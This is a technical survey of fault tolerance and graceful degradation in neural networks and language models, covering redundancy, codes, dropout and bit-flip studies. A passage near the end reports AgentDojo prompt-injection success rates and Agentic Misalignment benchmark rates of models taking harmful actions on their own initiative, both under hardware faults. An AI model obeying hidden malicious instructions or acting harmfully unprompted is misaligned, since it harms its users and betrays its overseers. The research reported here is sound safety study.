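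Von Neumann calculated how much redundancy is needed in a version built from NAND gates, which output 0 only if both inputs are 1. This version can reach any required reliability if each gate fails less than 1.07% of the time. With a failure rate of 0.5%, a step goes wrong about 3% of the time with bundles of 1,000 wires, but less than once in a billion times with bundles of 10,000. In his example, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes that each operate every five microseconds would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors.

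Von Neumann considered this impractical for the technology of the time, though not necessarily for a brain. Warren McCulloch, who had helped invent the artificial neuron, recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with the result because it required better neurons than he could expect in real brains. The calculation also assumes that each component fails independently and at a constant rate, and von Neumann called the constant rate unrealistic.

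Another difficulty is that a neuron may have thousands of inputs, whereas these gates have two or three. Norton (2026), in *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks*, studied networks of neurons that output only 0 or 1, with r copies of each neuron. Suppose a neuron should output 1 if any of its 1,000 inputs is 1, and all of them are currently 0. With r copies of every input, the neuron outputs 1 when about r/2 of the incoming values are 1. If each copy is wrong with probability ε, about 1,000rε of the values are 1 by mistake, which exceeds r/2 once ε is above 0.05%. Above that error rate, adding copies makes failure more likely. In general, Norton proved that this design works if ε is below 1/(2ek), where k is the largest number of inputs and e is about 2.718, and can fail if ε is above 1/(2k).

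### Why copies multiply and good codes do not

Longer computations need larger bundles, because every step is another chance to fail. For a computation of m steps to fail with probability at most δ, each step can fail with a probability of only about δ/m. Since a step's failure probability falls exponentially with the bundle size N, N grows only with the logarithm of m, so the overhead increases slowly but without limit. By von Neumann's formula, a computation a thousand times longer needs roughly 3,600 more wires in each bundle.

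Copying stored data has the same drawback. Suppose each bit has a 1% chance of flipping, and we want a 99% chance that all the data survives. Each bit needs five copies if there are a thousand bits, 11 if there are a million, and 15 if there are a billion. A code that protects long blocks of bits together avoids this. At the same error rate, the best codes need only about 9% extra bits for any amount of data, if the blocks are long enough.

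Coding theorists call a family of codes good if two fractions stay above fixed values as the blocks get longer. One is the rate, the number of data bits divided by the total number of bits. The other is the smallest share of bits that must change to turn one valid block into another. Copying fails this test because more copies per bit mean a lower rate.

A good code for storage is not automatically useful for computing, since a computer has to change the data without first removing its protection. Krishna and Zémor (2025), in *Tradeoffs on the volume of fault-tolerant circuits*, studied circuits that flip one encoded bit if another is 1. Let a code use n bits to store k bits of data, with any two valid blocks differing in at least d places. They proved that if such circuits have a fixed depth, k can be at most proportional to

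$$\frac{n}{d^{1/q}}$$

for some constant q greater than 1. As d grows, the rate k/n therefore shrinks to zero. The intuition is that a dense code spreads each data bit over many places that it shares with other data bits, so a short circuit can't change one bit without disturbing others.

Some efficient designs may still be possible, because the proof covers only linear codes, circuits of fixed depth and errors placed by an adversary. Krishna and Zémor also wanted codes that could serve for any computation, while a trained network needs a code for only one function. For some functions, though, some extra circuitry is unavoidable if the inputs arrive uncoded. Krishna and Zémor cite earlier proofs that a function sensitive to s of its input bits needs a circuit whose size is at least proportional to s log s. *On the Capacity of Noisy Computations* (2011) describes an older search for codes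 that would work as well for computation as the best codes do for storage. In that search, Peter Elias got negative results for operations that act on one bit position at a time.

### Computing with the brain's grid code

Copies are even less effective when the values are continuous. In *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022) considered two faults. A connection fails with probability p, in which case the receiving neuron reads 0, and every neuron's output contains random noise with standard deviation σ.

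Copies can deal with the first fault. Zlokapa and colleagues adapted von Neumann's triplication to ReLU neurons, using the median of three values instead of a majority vote. The neurons that calculate the median can also fail, so the design triplicates them too, level after level. This can make the error as small as desired if p is below about 3.72%.

Averaging N copies, however, only reduces the standard deviation of noise from σ to σ/√N. Reducing the noise to a hundredth takes 10,000 copies, whereas a few extra copies can make a wrong majority a hundred times rarer. Zlokapa and colleagues used a code found in grid cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at regularly spaced locations. The spacing differs between groups of cells, and each group encodes only how far the animal is through that group's cycle.

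This resembles the code made of remainders. With spacings of 3, 5 and 7, the position 8 lies 2/3, 3/5 and 1/7 of the way through the three cycles. In general, a position x has the phase φⱼ = x/λⱼ, without its whole-number part, for each spacing λⱼ. To decode the phases, the network gives every candidate position $x_k$ the score

$$\sum_{j=1}^{M} \cos\!\Big[2\pi\Big(\frac{x_k}{\lambda_j} - \varphi_j\Big)\Big]$$

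and picks the highest. In the example, 8 scores 3 and 5 scores about −0.7. If noise shifts the third phase from 0.14 to 0.3, 8 still scores 2.55, and no other position from 0 to 14 can score above 2.31. As the number of spacings M grows, the correct score grows in proportion to M but the random variation in the scores grows only as √M. The probability of a decoding error therefore falls exponentially.

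To compute with the code, the network can represent "false" by the phases of 0 and "true" by those of some number a. Adding the phases of two inputs gives the code for 0, a or 2a. A decoder identifies the sum, and for an AND gate, an encoder then outputs the code for a only if the sum was 2a. Decoding removes the accumulated noise at every gate, much as von Neumann's restoring stage does, even though the decoder's own neurons are noisy. The grid code can't reliably correct failed connections, so Zlokapa and colleagues placed these gates inside an established design that copies NAND gates and tolerates an error rate of about 9% per gate.

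They proved that if p and σ are below certain thresholds, a network can simulate N gates with an overall error probability of at most δ using a number of neurons proportional to N log(N/δ). The overhead per gate therefore grows with the size of the computation, as in von Neumann's design, even though the grid code is a good code for storing positions.

Zlokapa and colleagues also checked whether real neurons are reliable enough for their design. With ten spacings and 3,000 copies of each phase, it tolerated σ of about 1.4 and p of about 0.7, while biological estimates are about 0.5 for both. Most of this tolerance to noise seems to come from the copies. By their formula for general networks, the number of spacings grows as exp(aσ²), with a at least 39. For σ = 0.5, this factor is about 19,000, but averaging 3,000 copies reduces it to almost 1. They add that only experiments can determine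 whether brains compute this way.

### Training with faults

Training can also produce redundancy, without anyone designing a code. Suppose a neuron adds up the contributions $w_i y_i$, and dropout removes each with probability p and multiplies the others by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average unchanged. The expected squared error of the sum then increases by

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i (w_i y_i)^2 .$$

The sum of squares is 1 if a single input supplies a total of 1, but only 0.01 if 100 inputs supply 0.01 each. Training with dropout therefore favours spreading the total evenly across inputs, as in the averaging network. The formula is exact only for a simple sum, but it is closely related to the variance penalty that El-Mhamdi and colleagues added to training. They found that networks trained with their penalty were about as resilient as those trained with dropout.

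Noise on the weights instead favours networks that don't rely on large internal values, because independent noise with variance s² on every weight increases the expected squared error of the weighted sum by s² times the sum of the squared inputs. In 1994, Murray and Edwards reported that training with such noise improved fault tolerance. El-Mhamdi and colleagues found that dropout helped most when the dropout rate in training was close to the failure rate in use.

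Engineers can imitate an analog chip's errors while training a network to run on it. The network can learn to work around fixed defects in a particular chip. If the faults change on every run, it has to cope with a large range of possible faults, which McCourt and colleagues describe as harder. They note that others have trained particular models with billions of weights to tolerate analog hardware, but only at a single size, so it was unclear whether larger models would be more or less tolerant.

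### Does dropout give a 15–20% threshold?

In Senysh and Bychkov's NeuroComp project, each neuron runs on its own cheap microcontroller, so a neuron can physically fail. They state as a theorem in *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation* (2025) that a network trained with a dropout rate of 0.5 keeps working until about 15–20% of the neurons in a layer fail.

The theorem has no proof, only a short justification that reverses which losses are common and which are rare during training. According to the justification, a network missing fewer than 15–20% of its neurons is in a situation it met during training, while larger losses were rare or absent. But a dropout rate of 0.5 removes half the neurons on average. In a layer of ten, it removes exactly five about 25% of the time and two or fewer only 5% of the time, so training included far more cases with half the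 neurons missing than with 20% missing.

The measurements don't show a threshold either. Senysh and Bychkov tested a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons on an artificial prediction task:

| Neurons disabled | Rise in mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 4 | 30% |
| 5 | 49% |
| 6 | 88% |
| 7 | 180% |

The error rises faster with each loss, but it doesn't change abruptly between three and four lost neurons (15% and 20% of the hidden neurons). On average, the network can lose two neurons if the error may rise by 10%, and five if it may rise by 50%. The paper's conclusion also contradicts the table, putting the degradation at 10–30% for four to seven lost neurons when the measured range is 30–180%.

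Without any failures, a network trained without dropout had about 10% lower error than the network trained with it. After three failures, its error was almost twice that of the network trained with dropout, and after five it was more than three times as high. This supports the view that dropout creates useful redundancy, at least in one very small network.

### Language models trained on faulty hardware

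McCourt and colleagues tested whether redundancy from training keeps up as models grow. They used 40,000 GPU-hours to train thousands of language models similar to Llama 2, in 16 sizes from 7.9 million to 930 million parameters, on 79 million to 35 billion tokens of text. The simulated faults set random blocks of four elements to zero in the large matrix products. The fault probability p took 17 values from 0 to 0.2, and each fault-hardened model had the same fault rate in training and in use.

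They measured the effect of the faults by asking how large a fault-free model would have to be to perform equally well. If a fault-hardened model with N parameters matches a fault-free one with η parameters, its useful capacity is η/N, which corresponds to the rate of an error-correcting code. For example, a model with 500 million parameters that performs like a fault-free model with 200 million has a useful capacity of 40%.

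They found that useful capacity first fell as models grew and then recovered. To describe this, they added a term to the usual scaling law, which predicts a model's loss L from its size N and the number of training tokens D:

$$L = E + e^{\alpha_0 - \alpha_1 n - \alpha_2 n^2} + e^{\beta_0 - \beta_1 d}, \qquad n = \ln\frac{N}{N_0},\quad d = \ln\frac{D}{D_0}.$$

Here $E$ is the loss that remains however large the model or dataset, and $N_0$ and $D_0$ are fixed at 40 million. The new term is $\alpha_2 n^2$. McCourt and colleagues set $\alpha_2$ to 0 for fault-free models, but it was positive for fault-hardened ones, which means that each further increase in size helps more than the usual law predicts. At low fault rates, $\alpha_2$ rose as $\alpha_1$ fell. At high fault rates, $\alpha_2$ stopped rising while $\alpha_1$ kept falling, which they interpret as a sign that faults were overwhelming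 error correction.

Setting the losses of the two kinds of model equal, with unlimited training data and the same floor E, gives

$$\ln\frac{\eta}{N} = -c_0 - c_1 n + c_2 n^2, \qquad c_1 = 1-\frac{\alpha_1(p)}{\alpha_1(0)},\quad c_2 = \frac{\alpha_2(p)}{\alpha_1(0)}.$$

This is a parabola with its lowest point at n = c₁/(2c₂). With the made-up values c₀ = 1, c₁ = 0.2 and c₂ = 0.05, useful capacity would be 37% at 40 million parameters, 30% at 300 million and 32% at 930 million.

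Fault-hardened models also need more training data, because $\beta_1$ falls as p rises, and the relative data requirement grows with D. If $\beta_1$ were 10% lower than without faults, every tenfold increase in D would raise the relative data requirement by another 26%. The fitted law therefore sets no limit on the data overhead, even if the parameter overhead stays limited.

#### Models trained without faults

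Fault-blind models did far worse on faulty hardware. McCourt and colleagues tested models with 50 million parameters after eight different amounts of training. More training data normally improves a model, but at high enough fault rates it could make a fault-blind model worse. They suggest that the growing number of super weights may be the cause.

The faults spread the probabilities more evenly over the possible next tokens, which simple rescaling could correct. They also scrambled the scores behind those probabilities, and no rescaling could undo that. Fault-blind models lost capacity to scrambling as soon as faults appeared, while fault-hardened models lost almost none until the fault rate exceeded the rate used in training.

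### Have the models learned a good code?

McCourt and colleagues argue that the models have learned something like a good code, because useful capacity recovers as the models grow. They reason that relying on copies would make it fall steadily towards zero, so the models probably use a more efficient form of protection. The overhead of a good code stays a fixed fraction at any size, so they conjecture that below some threshold fault rate, useful capacity stays above a positive constant however large the models become.

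Their expectation about copies is plausible, but they do not derive it for neural networks. In von Neumann's machines, the number of copies grows because every step must be correct. A language model can tolerate many small errors because its loss is an average over many predictions. Larger models also have wider layers, so each sum includes more products. If the faults in those products are independent, the sum can have less relative noise, as in the averaging network. This averaging may explain the recovery without any error-correcting code.

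The evidence for the recovery itself is fairly strong within the tested range. The usual scaling law fits the fault-hardened models badly, and the same curve appears when useful capacity is calculated from individual training runs instead of the fitted size term. But that calculation first subtracts the estimated effect of limited training data. The ten smaller sizes were trained on up to 320 tokens per parameter and the six largest on no more than 20, so the correction for the sizes that matter most to the recovery depends heavily on results from smaller models.

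Nobody has yet found a code in the models' weights. McCourt and colleagues infer that one exists from the models' performance alone, and have published the weights so that others can look for it. They note that networks trained to navigate have developed patterns like those of grid cells, and that their own earlier work found error-correcting codes emerging in noisy systems that adapt. These findings make a learned code more plausible, but Krishna and Zémor's result shows that even a good code might not keep its constant overhead when a network computes with it.

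#### The loss floor

Within this scaling law, the conjecture also requires that faults below the threshold don't raise the loss floor at all. If they raised it even slightly, a fault-hardened model of any size could never get below the higher floor, but a fault-free model of some finite size could. As N grew, η would approach that finite size, so η/N would fall to zero.

The experiments couldn't test whether the floor, E, rises with the fault rate p, because even the largest models were still far above it. McCourt and colleagues fixed E at 1.55 for all fault rates. They also tried 1.85, again for all fault rates, and saw no meaningful change in most of the other coefficients. A higher floor for faulty models can't explain the recovery, though, because it would make their improvement level off at large sizes rather than speed up.

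The fitted parabola also can't continue indefinitely. With the made-up values above, useful capacity would reach about 160% at 100 billion parameters, so a faulty model would outperform a fault-free model of the same size. McCourt and colleagues expect capacity either to level off near 100% or to collapse, depending on how much the faults raise the floor. Their largest model has just under a billion parameters, which is too small to tell these outcomes apart.

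#### The parts that never fail

The simulated faults were also easier to handle than those in von Neumann's hardware. They were limited to missing values, and occurred only in the large matrix products. The parts that never fail include the embeddings, normalisation steps, residual additions and final layer. These do little of the arithmetic, but they occur throughout the network, and some of them may act as perfectly reliable restoring stages. Zlokapa and colleagues reserve the term "fault tolerance" for systems in which the correcting parts can fail too. By that definition, the experiments show error correction with some reliable parts, and the conjecture would need a further test in which every part can fail.

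McCourt and colleagues estimate that extending the experiments to about 100 billion parameters would take around 100 million GPU-hours. They suggest first training small models on simpler data, where models can get close to the loss floor. Such experiments could test directly whether faults raise that floor.

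## Graceful degradation: what it means and whether trained networks show it

Every guarantee described so far holds only up to some number or rate of failures. Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007) point out in *Graceful Degradation Via Versions* that real systems sometimes exceed such limits and may then stop working altogether. They recommend graceful degradation as a complement to fault tolerance, for when a design's assumptions turn out to be wrong.

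In distributed computing, graceful degradation has a strict meaning. A system degrades gracefully if it still meets a weaker guarantee, stated in advance, when it can no longer meet its full one. Neural network researchers usually use the term more loosely to mean that accuracy falls smoothly as damage increases, whether or not any level of performance is guaranteed.

### Weaker promises

*Inexact Agreement* (Mahaney and Schneider, 1985) applies the term "graceful degradation" to machines that each hold an approximate reading of the same quantity, such as the time. The machines exchange readings and compute new ones, which should be closer together and still close to the true value. This works as long as fewer than a third of the machines are faulty. Beyond that, with up to two thirds faulty, the working machines are no longer guaranteed to converge fully, but a weaker guarantee still holds.

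Protocols for exact agreement can make a similar trade. By the 3f + 1 rule, seven generals can reach full agreement despite two traitors. Alternatively, they can have full agreement with up to one traitor and a weaker guarantee with two to four. Under the weaker guarantee, some loyal lieutenants may hold a default value that means "no decision", but the rest all hold the same order, so no two act on conflicting orders. In general, n generals can have full agreement with up to m traitors and the weaker guarantee with up to u if n > 2m + u.

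*Specifying graceful degradation* (Herlihy and Wing, 1991) gives a general method for writing down such promises, called a relaxation lattice. The designer attaches a specification to each set of constraints that the program may be able to satisfy. While the program can satisfy the strongest set, it must show its preferred behaviour. If a crash or a broken connection means it can satisfy only a weaker set, the specification also permits behaviour that is undesired but tolerated. For example, a print server might normally print jobs strictly in order of arrival, but after a fault it might guarantee only that job n never prints before job n − 2.

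### Failing no worse than the parts

Jayanti, Chandra and Toueg (1992), in *Fault-Tolerant Wait-Free Shared Objects*, studied shared objects, such as a queue that several programs use at once, built from simpler objects that may be faulty. A construction degrades gracefully if the composite object never fails in a worse way than its parts, even when all of them fail. For instance, if the parts can fail only by returning error signals, the composite must never return a wrong answer.

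Graceful degradation can require more parts than fault tolerance alone. Consider a consensus object, which receives a proposed value from each program and must return the same value to all of them. Suppose faulty parts sometimes return an error signal instead of an answer. Tolerating t faulty parts then takes only t + 1 parts. Each program queries the parts in turn, adopts any value it receives, and keeps its current value if it gets an error signal. One working part is enough, because every program leaves it with the same value. But if all the parts fail, each program may keep its own value, and the programs disagree without warning. Jayanti and colleagues proved that graceful degradation takes at least 2t + 1 parts, so tolerating two faulty parts takes at least five parts instead of three.

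Graceful degradation is often impossible for crashes. In this model, a crashed object returns an error signal to every later request. If one part of a composite object crashes, a request that needs that part gets an error signal, but the next request may use only working parts and succeed. The composite object has then suffered an omission failure, which is more severe than the crash of its part. *Benign Failure Models for Shared Memory* (1993) explains that designers still want graceful degradation because it lets them use a construction as a module in a larger one. Without it, they have to analyse the whole system at once.

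By this standard, ordinary neural networks do not degrade gracefully. When a neuron crashes, the network keeps producing answers instead of stopping or returning an error signal, so a crash in one neuron can lead to a wrong output from the whole network.

### Smooth curves and what they can hide

The connectionists, who revived neural networks in the 1980s as models of the mind, used the term more loosely. McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton (1986), in *The Appeal of PDP*, describe a small network that stores facts about the members of two gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. Each member has a unit linked to units for that member's name, gang, age and other properties. Activating the units for "Shark" and "20s" retrieves Ken, the only person who fits. If a query contains a wrong detail, the right person's unit is less active, but it is still the most active unless the error makes the query fit someone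 else better. *The Appeal of PDP* calls this graceful degradation, although the fault is in the query and the network is intact.

Others use the term for damage to the network itself. The online textbook chapter *Parallel Distributed Processing* lists graceful degradation as one of the basic properties of neural networks, and applies the term to interference with units or connections.

A smooth curve is weak evidence of this property if it shows an average over many damaged copies. The averaging and copying networks from earlier sections show why. When k of their 100 neurons crash at random, the average output falls from 1 to 1 − k/100 in both:

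| Neurons lost | Averaging network, every copy | Copying network, average | Copies of the copying network that output 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 20% |

Both networks have the same straight curve, but every copy of the copying network works perfectly until it fails completely. Telling the two networks apart requires looking at individual copies.

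### The early dispute

Around 1990, many researchers assumed that neural networks were inherently fault tolerant, partly by analogy with the brain. In *Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks*, Séquin and Clay (1990) instead disabled neurons at random during training to make networks tolerate such losses.

In a doctoral thesis, Bolt (1992) examined the assumption that neural networks are inherently fault tolerant. Bolt concluded that they can be fault tolerant if training spreads information evenly over the network, but that ordinary backpropagation does not do this. Without an even spread, a single critical fault can make the network fail for a whole region of inputs.

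Phatak and Koren (1995) distinguished complete from partial fault tolerance. They proved that a feed-forward network needs at least triple redundancy to survive every possible single fault, and in their simulations it usually needed much more. Yet their networks had good partial tolerance without any added neurons. Most faults did little harm, so average results looked good, but a few did serious harm, which explains how both sides could find support for their views.

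### One flipped bit in a language model

Researchers can also test the same question on language models, which are far larger networks. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, tested three models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters, from Microsoft, DeepSeek and Google, on 13 tasks. In each trial they flipped a single bit at a random location, either in a weight, where the error persists, or in an intermediate result, where it occurs once. They ran ten trials for every test question and distinguished between faults that occur while the model processes the prompt, while it generates its first token and while it generates the rest.

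The averages over the three models, for faults during the first token, show how the effect depends on the task:

| Task | No fault | Flip in an intermediate result | Flip in a weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science, multiple choice) | 76.3% | 73.4% | 75.8% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 83.7% | 79.5% | 83.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 61.2% | 60.0% | 59.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 42.4% | 38.5% | 37.4% |

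In the multiple-choice tasks, the first token is the answer, so a wrong intermediate result does the most harm while the model is generating that token, and later faults do almost none. In longer answers, a damaged weight is worse than a wrong intermediate result because it also affects every later token.

No task's average fell by more than about five points, but that is still a large loss from a fault in one bit. Google's Gemma solved 32.2% of the programming problems when intact and 26.9% with a damaged weight, a drop of about a sixth. Low scores can also make a model look more robust than it is. On a test in less common languages, faults hardly changed the models' accuracy because it was already close to chance.

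#### Where the damage comes from

The averages don't show how much the effect of a flip depends on which bit is flipped. The models used a 16-bit number format, float16, in which the highest exponent bit largely determines a number's size. Flipping that bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. When Huang and colleagues flipped it in intermediate results while Microsoft's Phi processed the prompt, accuracy on BoolQ fell from 84.0% to 62.8%. Flips in any other position left accuracy above 80%.

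One random flip in 16 hits the highest exponent bit. If only those flips did harm, the average accuracy would fall by (84.0 − 62.8)/16, or 1.3 points. The average fall they measured for random flips of this kind was also 1.3 points, so almost all of the loss could come from that one bit position. This is much closer to the copying network than to the averaging network.

The number format matters for the same reason. Bfloat16, another common 16-bit format, uses more of its bits for the exponent, so the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Of the formats they compared, bfloat16 recovered worst from errors and integers recovered best, because a flipped bit in a small integer cannot produce an enormous number.

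#### Which parts are sensitive

The last three or four blocks of each model were the most sensitive. Huang and colleagues attribute this to self-correction, in which later blocks can reduce an error from an earlier one, so an error near the end has few blocks left to reduce it. The effect was modest, though. With comparable faults in Phi, accuracy on ARC was between 81.3% and 82.2% for the first 29 blocks and between 80.2% and 80.4% for the last three. The intact model scored 85.2%, so faults in the early blocks still caused at least 60% as much loss as faults in the last three, and the later blocks left much of the damage uncorrected.

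Within the last block, the final layer of the feed-forward step was the most sensitive. This step expands the vector, from 3,072 numbers to 16,384 in Phi, and then contracts it. Errors in the expanding layer did the least harm. Huang and colleagues suggest that expansion spreads an error thinly, while contraction concentrates it. The residual connection may also contribute, because it adds the contracting layer's output directly to the vector that the rest of the model uses.

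They also tested a mixture-of-experts model, which has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. It withstood damaged weights better than the smaller Phi model because many of the damaged weights belonged to experts that were not in use. However, a single error in the router, the component that selects the experts, could severely reduce accuracy. The router has less than 0.1% of the parameters, so random faults rarely hit it and such errors have little effect on the average result.

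### Faults in the processor's instructions

A processor has to calculate where in memory to find weights and intermediate results before it can do arithmetic on them, and a fault in that calculation can crash the program. To include such faults, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in the values that individual GPU instructions work on. They tested six models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters and counted a run as abnormal if it crashed or produced even one token that differed from the fault-free output.

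On average, one fault made 21.7% of runs abnormal, and eight faults made 85.6% abnormal. If each fault had a 21.7% chance of spoiling a run, independently of the others, eight faults would spoil

$$1 - (1 - 0.217)^8 \approx 85.9\%$$

of runs, which is almost exactly what Chai and colleagues measured. The rate therefore rises smoothly and has no threshold, but this is no sign of graceful degradation. The same curve would appear if each fault either spoiled a run by itself or did nothing.

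As the number of faults rose, crashes increased much faster than silent errors, probably because many runs crashed before producing a wrong answer. Most of the crashes came from invalid memory addresses or register numbers. Heavier damage therefore more often led to a failure that the user would notice. In the hierarchy of failure models, a crash is also milder than a wrong value.

Chai and colleagues traced 200 silent errors to their causes. Wrong numbers caused 89% of them, and the rest came from wrong addresses, which made the program read or write the wrong data. In one case, a bit flip turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷. Flips in the highest exponent bit were again the most dangerous, causing silent errors in up to 24% of runs, compared with less than 1% for flips in the low-order bits.

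But the sensitive layers differed from those Huang and colleagues had found. In the larger Llama model, the first layer was by far the most vulnerable, with an error rate of nearly 30%. GPT-2 had several weak layers, some near the start, and the two Qwen models each had a weak layer in the second half. The studies used different models and measures of harm, so they don't directly contradict each other, but a designer can't assume that protecting the last few blocks is enough.

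Within each model family, the larger model had fewer abnormal runs overall, but its weakest layers generally had higher error rates than the smaller model's.

### From faulty reasoning to nonsense

Both of these studies used only a few faults per run. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, covered a much wider range by flipping each bit of the weights with a set probability, from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits. At the lowest rate, about one run in nine would have a flip, while at 10⁻⁹ each run would have about 112 flips.

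The corrupted answers fell into four types: nonsense tokens, drifting between languages, fluent text with faulty reasoning, and answers that stop too early. On competition mathematics, most corrupted answers at low error rates were fluent but badly reasoned. Language drift and early stopping appeared at intermediate rates, and nonsense dominated at high rates. In programming, faulty reasoning dominated up to an error rate of 10⁻⁹, beyond which all corrupted answers were nonsense.

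Wen and colleagues attribute this sudden change to the strict rules of program code. But they used different models for the two tasks, so the models may be part of the reason. The percentages describe the mix of types among corrupted answers, not how many answers were corrupted.

The mildest damage may mislead users the most, because they can recognise nonsense immediately but have to check fluent reasoning step by step. Accuracy does not capture this difference, since both kinds of answer count as wrong.

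Some larger models lost accuracy at lower bit error rates than smaller ones. This is partly to be expected, because at the same rate a model with five times as many bits has five times as many flips. To compare designs fairly, researchers would also have to test them with the same number of flips.

### Agents that can try again

An agent uses a language model repeatedly to choose an action, read the result and choose the next action. This gives it chances to correct a mistake, but a damaged weight affects every step. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) ran 218 tasks a total of 6,814 times, including more than 4,300 runs with a fault. In each faulty run, they flipped two bits in one random weight and left the damage in place for the whole run. Their main model, Qwen3.6-27B, has 27 billion parameters.

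On a benchmark of smart-home commands, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%, while average output grew by 51%, from 1,656 to 2,505 tokens. Most runs did not become much longer. The increase came mainly from what Rubey and colleagues call token storms, in which the model repeats a single token until it reaches its length limit. Across all three benchmarks, average output rose by 38%, and runs with token storms accounted for 96% of the increase, so almost no individual run was close to the average.

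The second benchmark, AgentDojo, allows several steps per task, so they could measure how often agents recovered. An agent that made an invalid request to a tool sometimes found that its intended change had not happened, or compared the request with the tool's description, and then sent a corrected one. Agents never recovered from token storms:

| Model | Runs with token storms | Share that recovered | Invalid tool requests | Share that recovered |
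|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.3% | 0% | 11.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.3% | 0% | 61.4% | 25.9% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 4.8% | 0% | 2.3% | 3.3% |

The zero is partly a result of the benchmark's rules, which end a run when a step contains no valid action. A real service could repeat the step. The faults probably don't account for all of the 61.4% for Qwen3.8-27B. A random change to one weight out of 27 billion should not invalidate most tool requests, so the intact model probably makes many invalid ones too.

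Under other faults, the agent still wrote fluently and produced correctly formatted actions, but their content was wrong. Examples include a misread number, an unjustified change to a transaction and a report sent to the wrong recipient. These faults are more dangerous than token storms because the form of the output doesn't reveal the mistake.

#### Effects on security and alignment

AgentDojo also measures how often agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. This rate, averaged over random faults, hardly changed for any of the three models. For Qwen3.6-27B, for example, it fell from 32.7% to 32.5%.

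Rubey and colleagues then took a single fault that had led to a successful attack and tested the damaged model on the whole benchmark. The attack success rate rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% in tasks set in the messaging service Slack. The model still completed its proper tasks about as often, 58% of the time compared with 56% before. A fault can therefore make a model much less secure without reducing its measured ability, and an accuracy curve would not reveal such damage. Because they chose this fault for the harm it had done, the result doesn't show how common such faults are.

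The third benchmark, Agentic Misalignment, places a model in scenarios where it may take harmful actions on its own initiative. The results differed between models:

| Model | Harmful actions, no fault | Harmful actions, with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 5.6% | 4.5% |

The differences may be due to chance. All the fault-free percentages are multiples of 1/18, which suggests few fault-free runs. If there were only 18 per model, 5.6% would be a single run, and even the nine-point rise for Qwen3.6-27B would be within normal variation. Rubey and colleagues say that stricter statistics are needed to separate the effects of faults from ordinary differences between runs.

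### One weight among billions

Random faults almost never hit the most important weights. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight, which they call a super weight, to zero in a model with 7 billion parameters. The model could no longer write sensible text, and its accuracy on standard tests fell to the level of guessing. Removing 7,000 other very large weights, including some larger than the super weight, lowered accuracy by no more than a few percentage points. The models they examined had at most six super weights each, all in the contracting layer of the feed-forward step in early blocks. Huang and colleagues found this kind of layer the most sensitive.

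Fault-injection experiments of the usual size are very unlikely to find such weights. If a model with 27 billion parameters has six super weights, the chance that 4,300 random faults hit even one of them is about one in a million. A graph of average accuracy against the number of randomly removed weights would start almost flat, even though removing one particular weight would ruin the model. An attacker who can choose which bits to flip can do far more damage with a few flips than random faults usually do.

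Super weights therefore can't explain the token storms, which affected 11.3% of Qwen3.6-27B's runs on AgentDojo. Enormous values in ordinary weights are a more likely cause. If the weights have 16 bits, two random flips include the highest exponent bit 12.5% of the time. But the same calculation applies to the other two models, which had far fewer token storms, so an enormous weight must often do too little harm to cause one.

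The two cases correspond to different failure models. A super weight is dangerous even if it only crashes, because the model depends on its contribution, while an ordinary weight is dangerous only if it becomes Byzantine and sends a value large enough to overwhelm the others. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's lemma had already shown that a single neuron can do this if its output is unbounded.

### Missing layers and self-repair

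Language models cope much better with missing contributions, apart from those of super weights. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones without retraining, and the models still made 72–95% of their original predictions. The first layer was an exception, since the later layers could not work without it. Residual connections make this tolerance possible because they pass the vector on even when a layer is missing.

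Whether a network appears to degrade gracefully can depend on how its performance is measured. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed many consecutive layers and then briefly retrained the rest. Some models kept most of their accuracy on question-answering tests until nearly half the layers were gone, when it fell abruptly to chance. Yet their average loss in predicting the next token rose smoothly through the same range.

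For example, suppose the right answer's score is 2 points ahead of the runner-up's, and each missing layer reduces that lead by 0.3. With six layers missing, the lead is 0.2 and the answer is still right, but losing a seventh makes it wrong. If many questions have similar leads, accuracy stays level for a while and then collapses, even though each missing layer reduces the leads by the same amount. The remaining lead determines how many more layers the network can lose before its answer changes, and a test that counts only right and wrong answers does not measure it.

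Later parts of a model can also compensate for a missing earlier part. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disabled individual attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model and found that later attention layers often made up for part of the loss. This self-repair is surprising because the model was trained without dropout, so it had never had to work with parts missing. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several model families when they disabled individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. The repair was usually incomplete and varied considerably between prompts.

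Some of this compensation requires no specialised backup. Before the final layer, a normalisation step divides the vector by its size, so when one contribution disappears, the others count for more. Rushing and Nanda found that this alone could make up for as much as 30% of an attention head's direct effect on the output.

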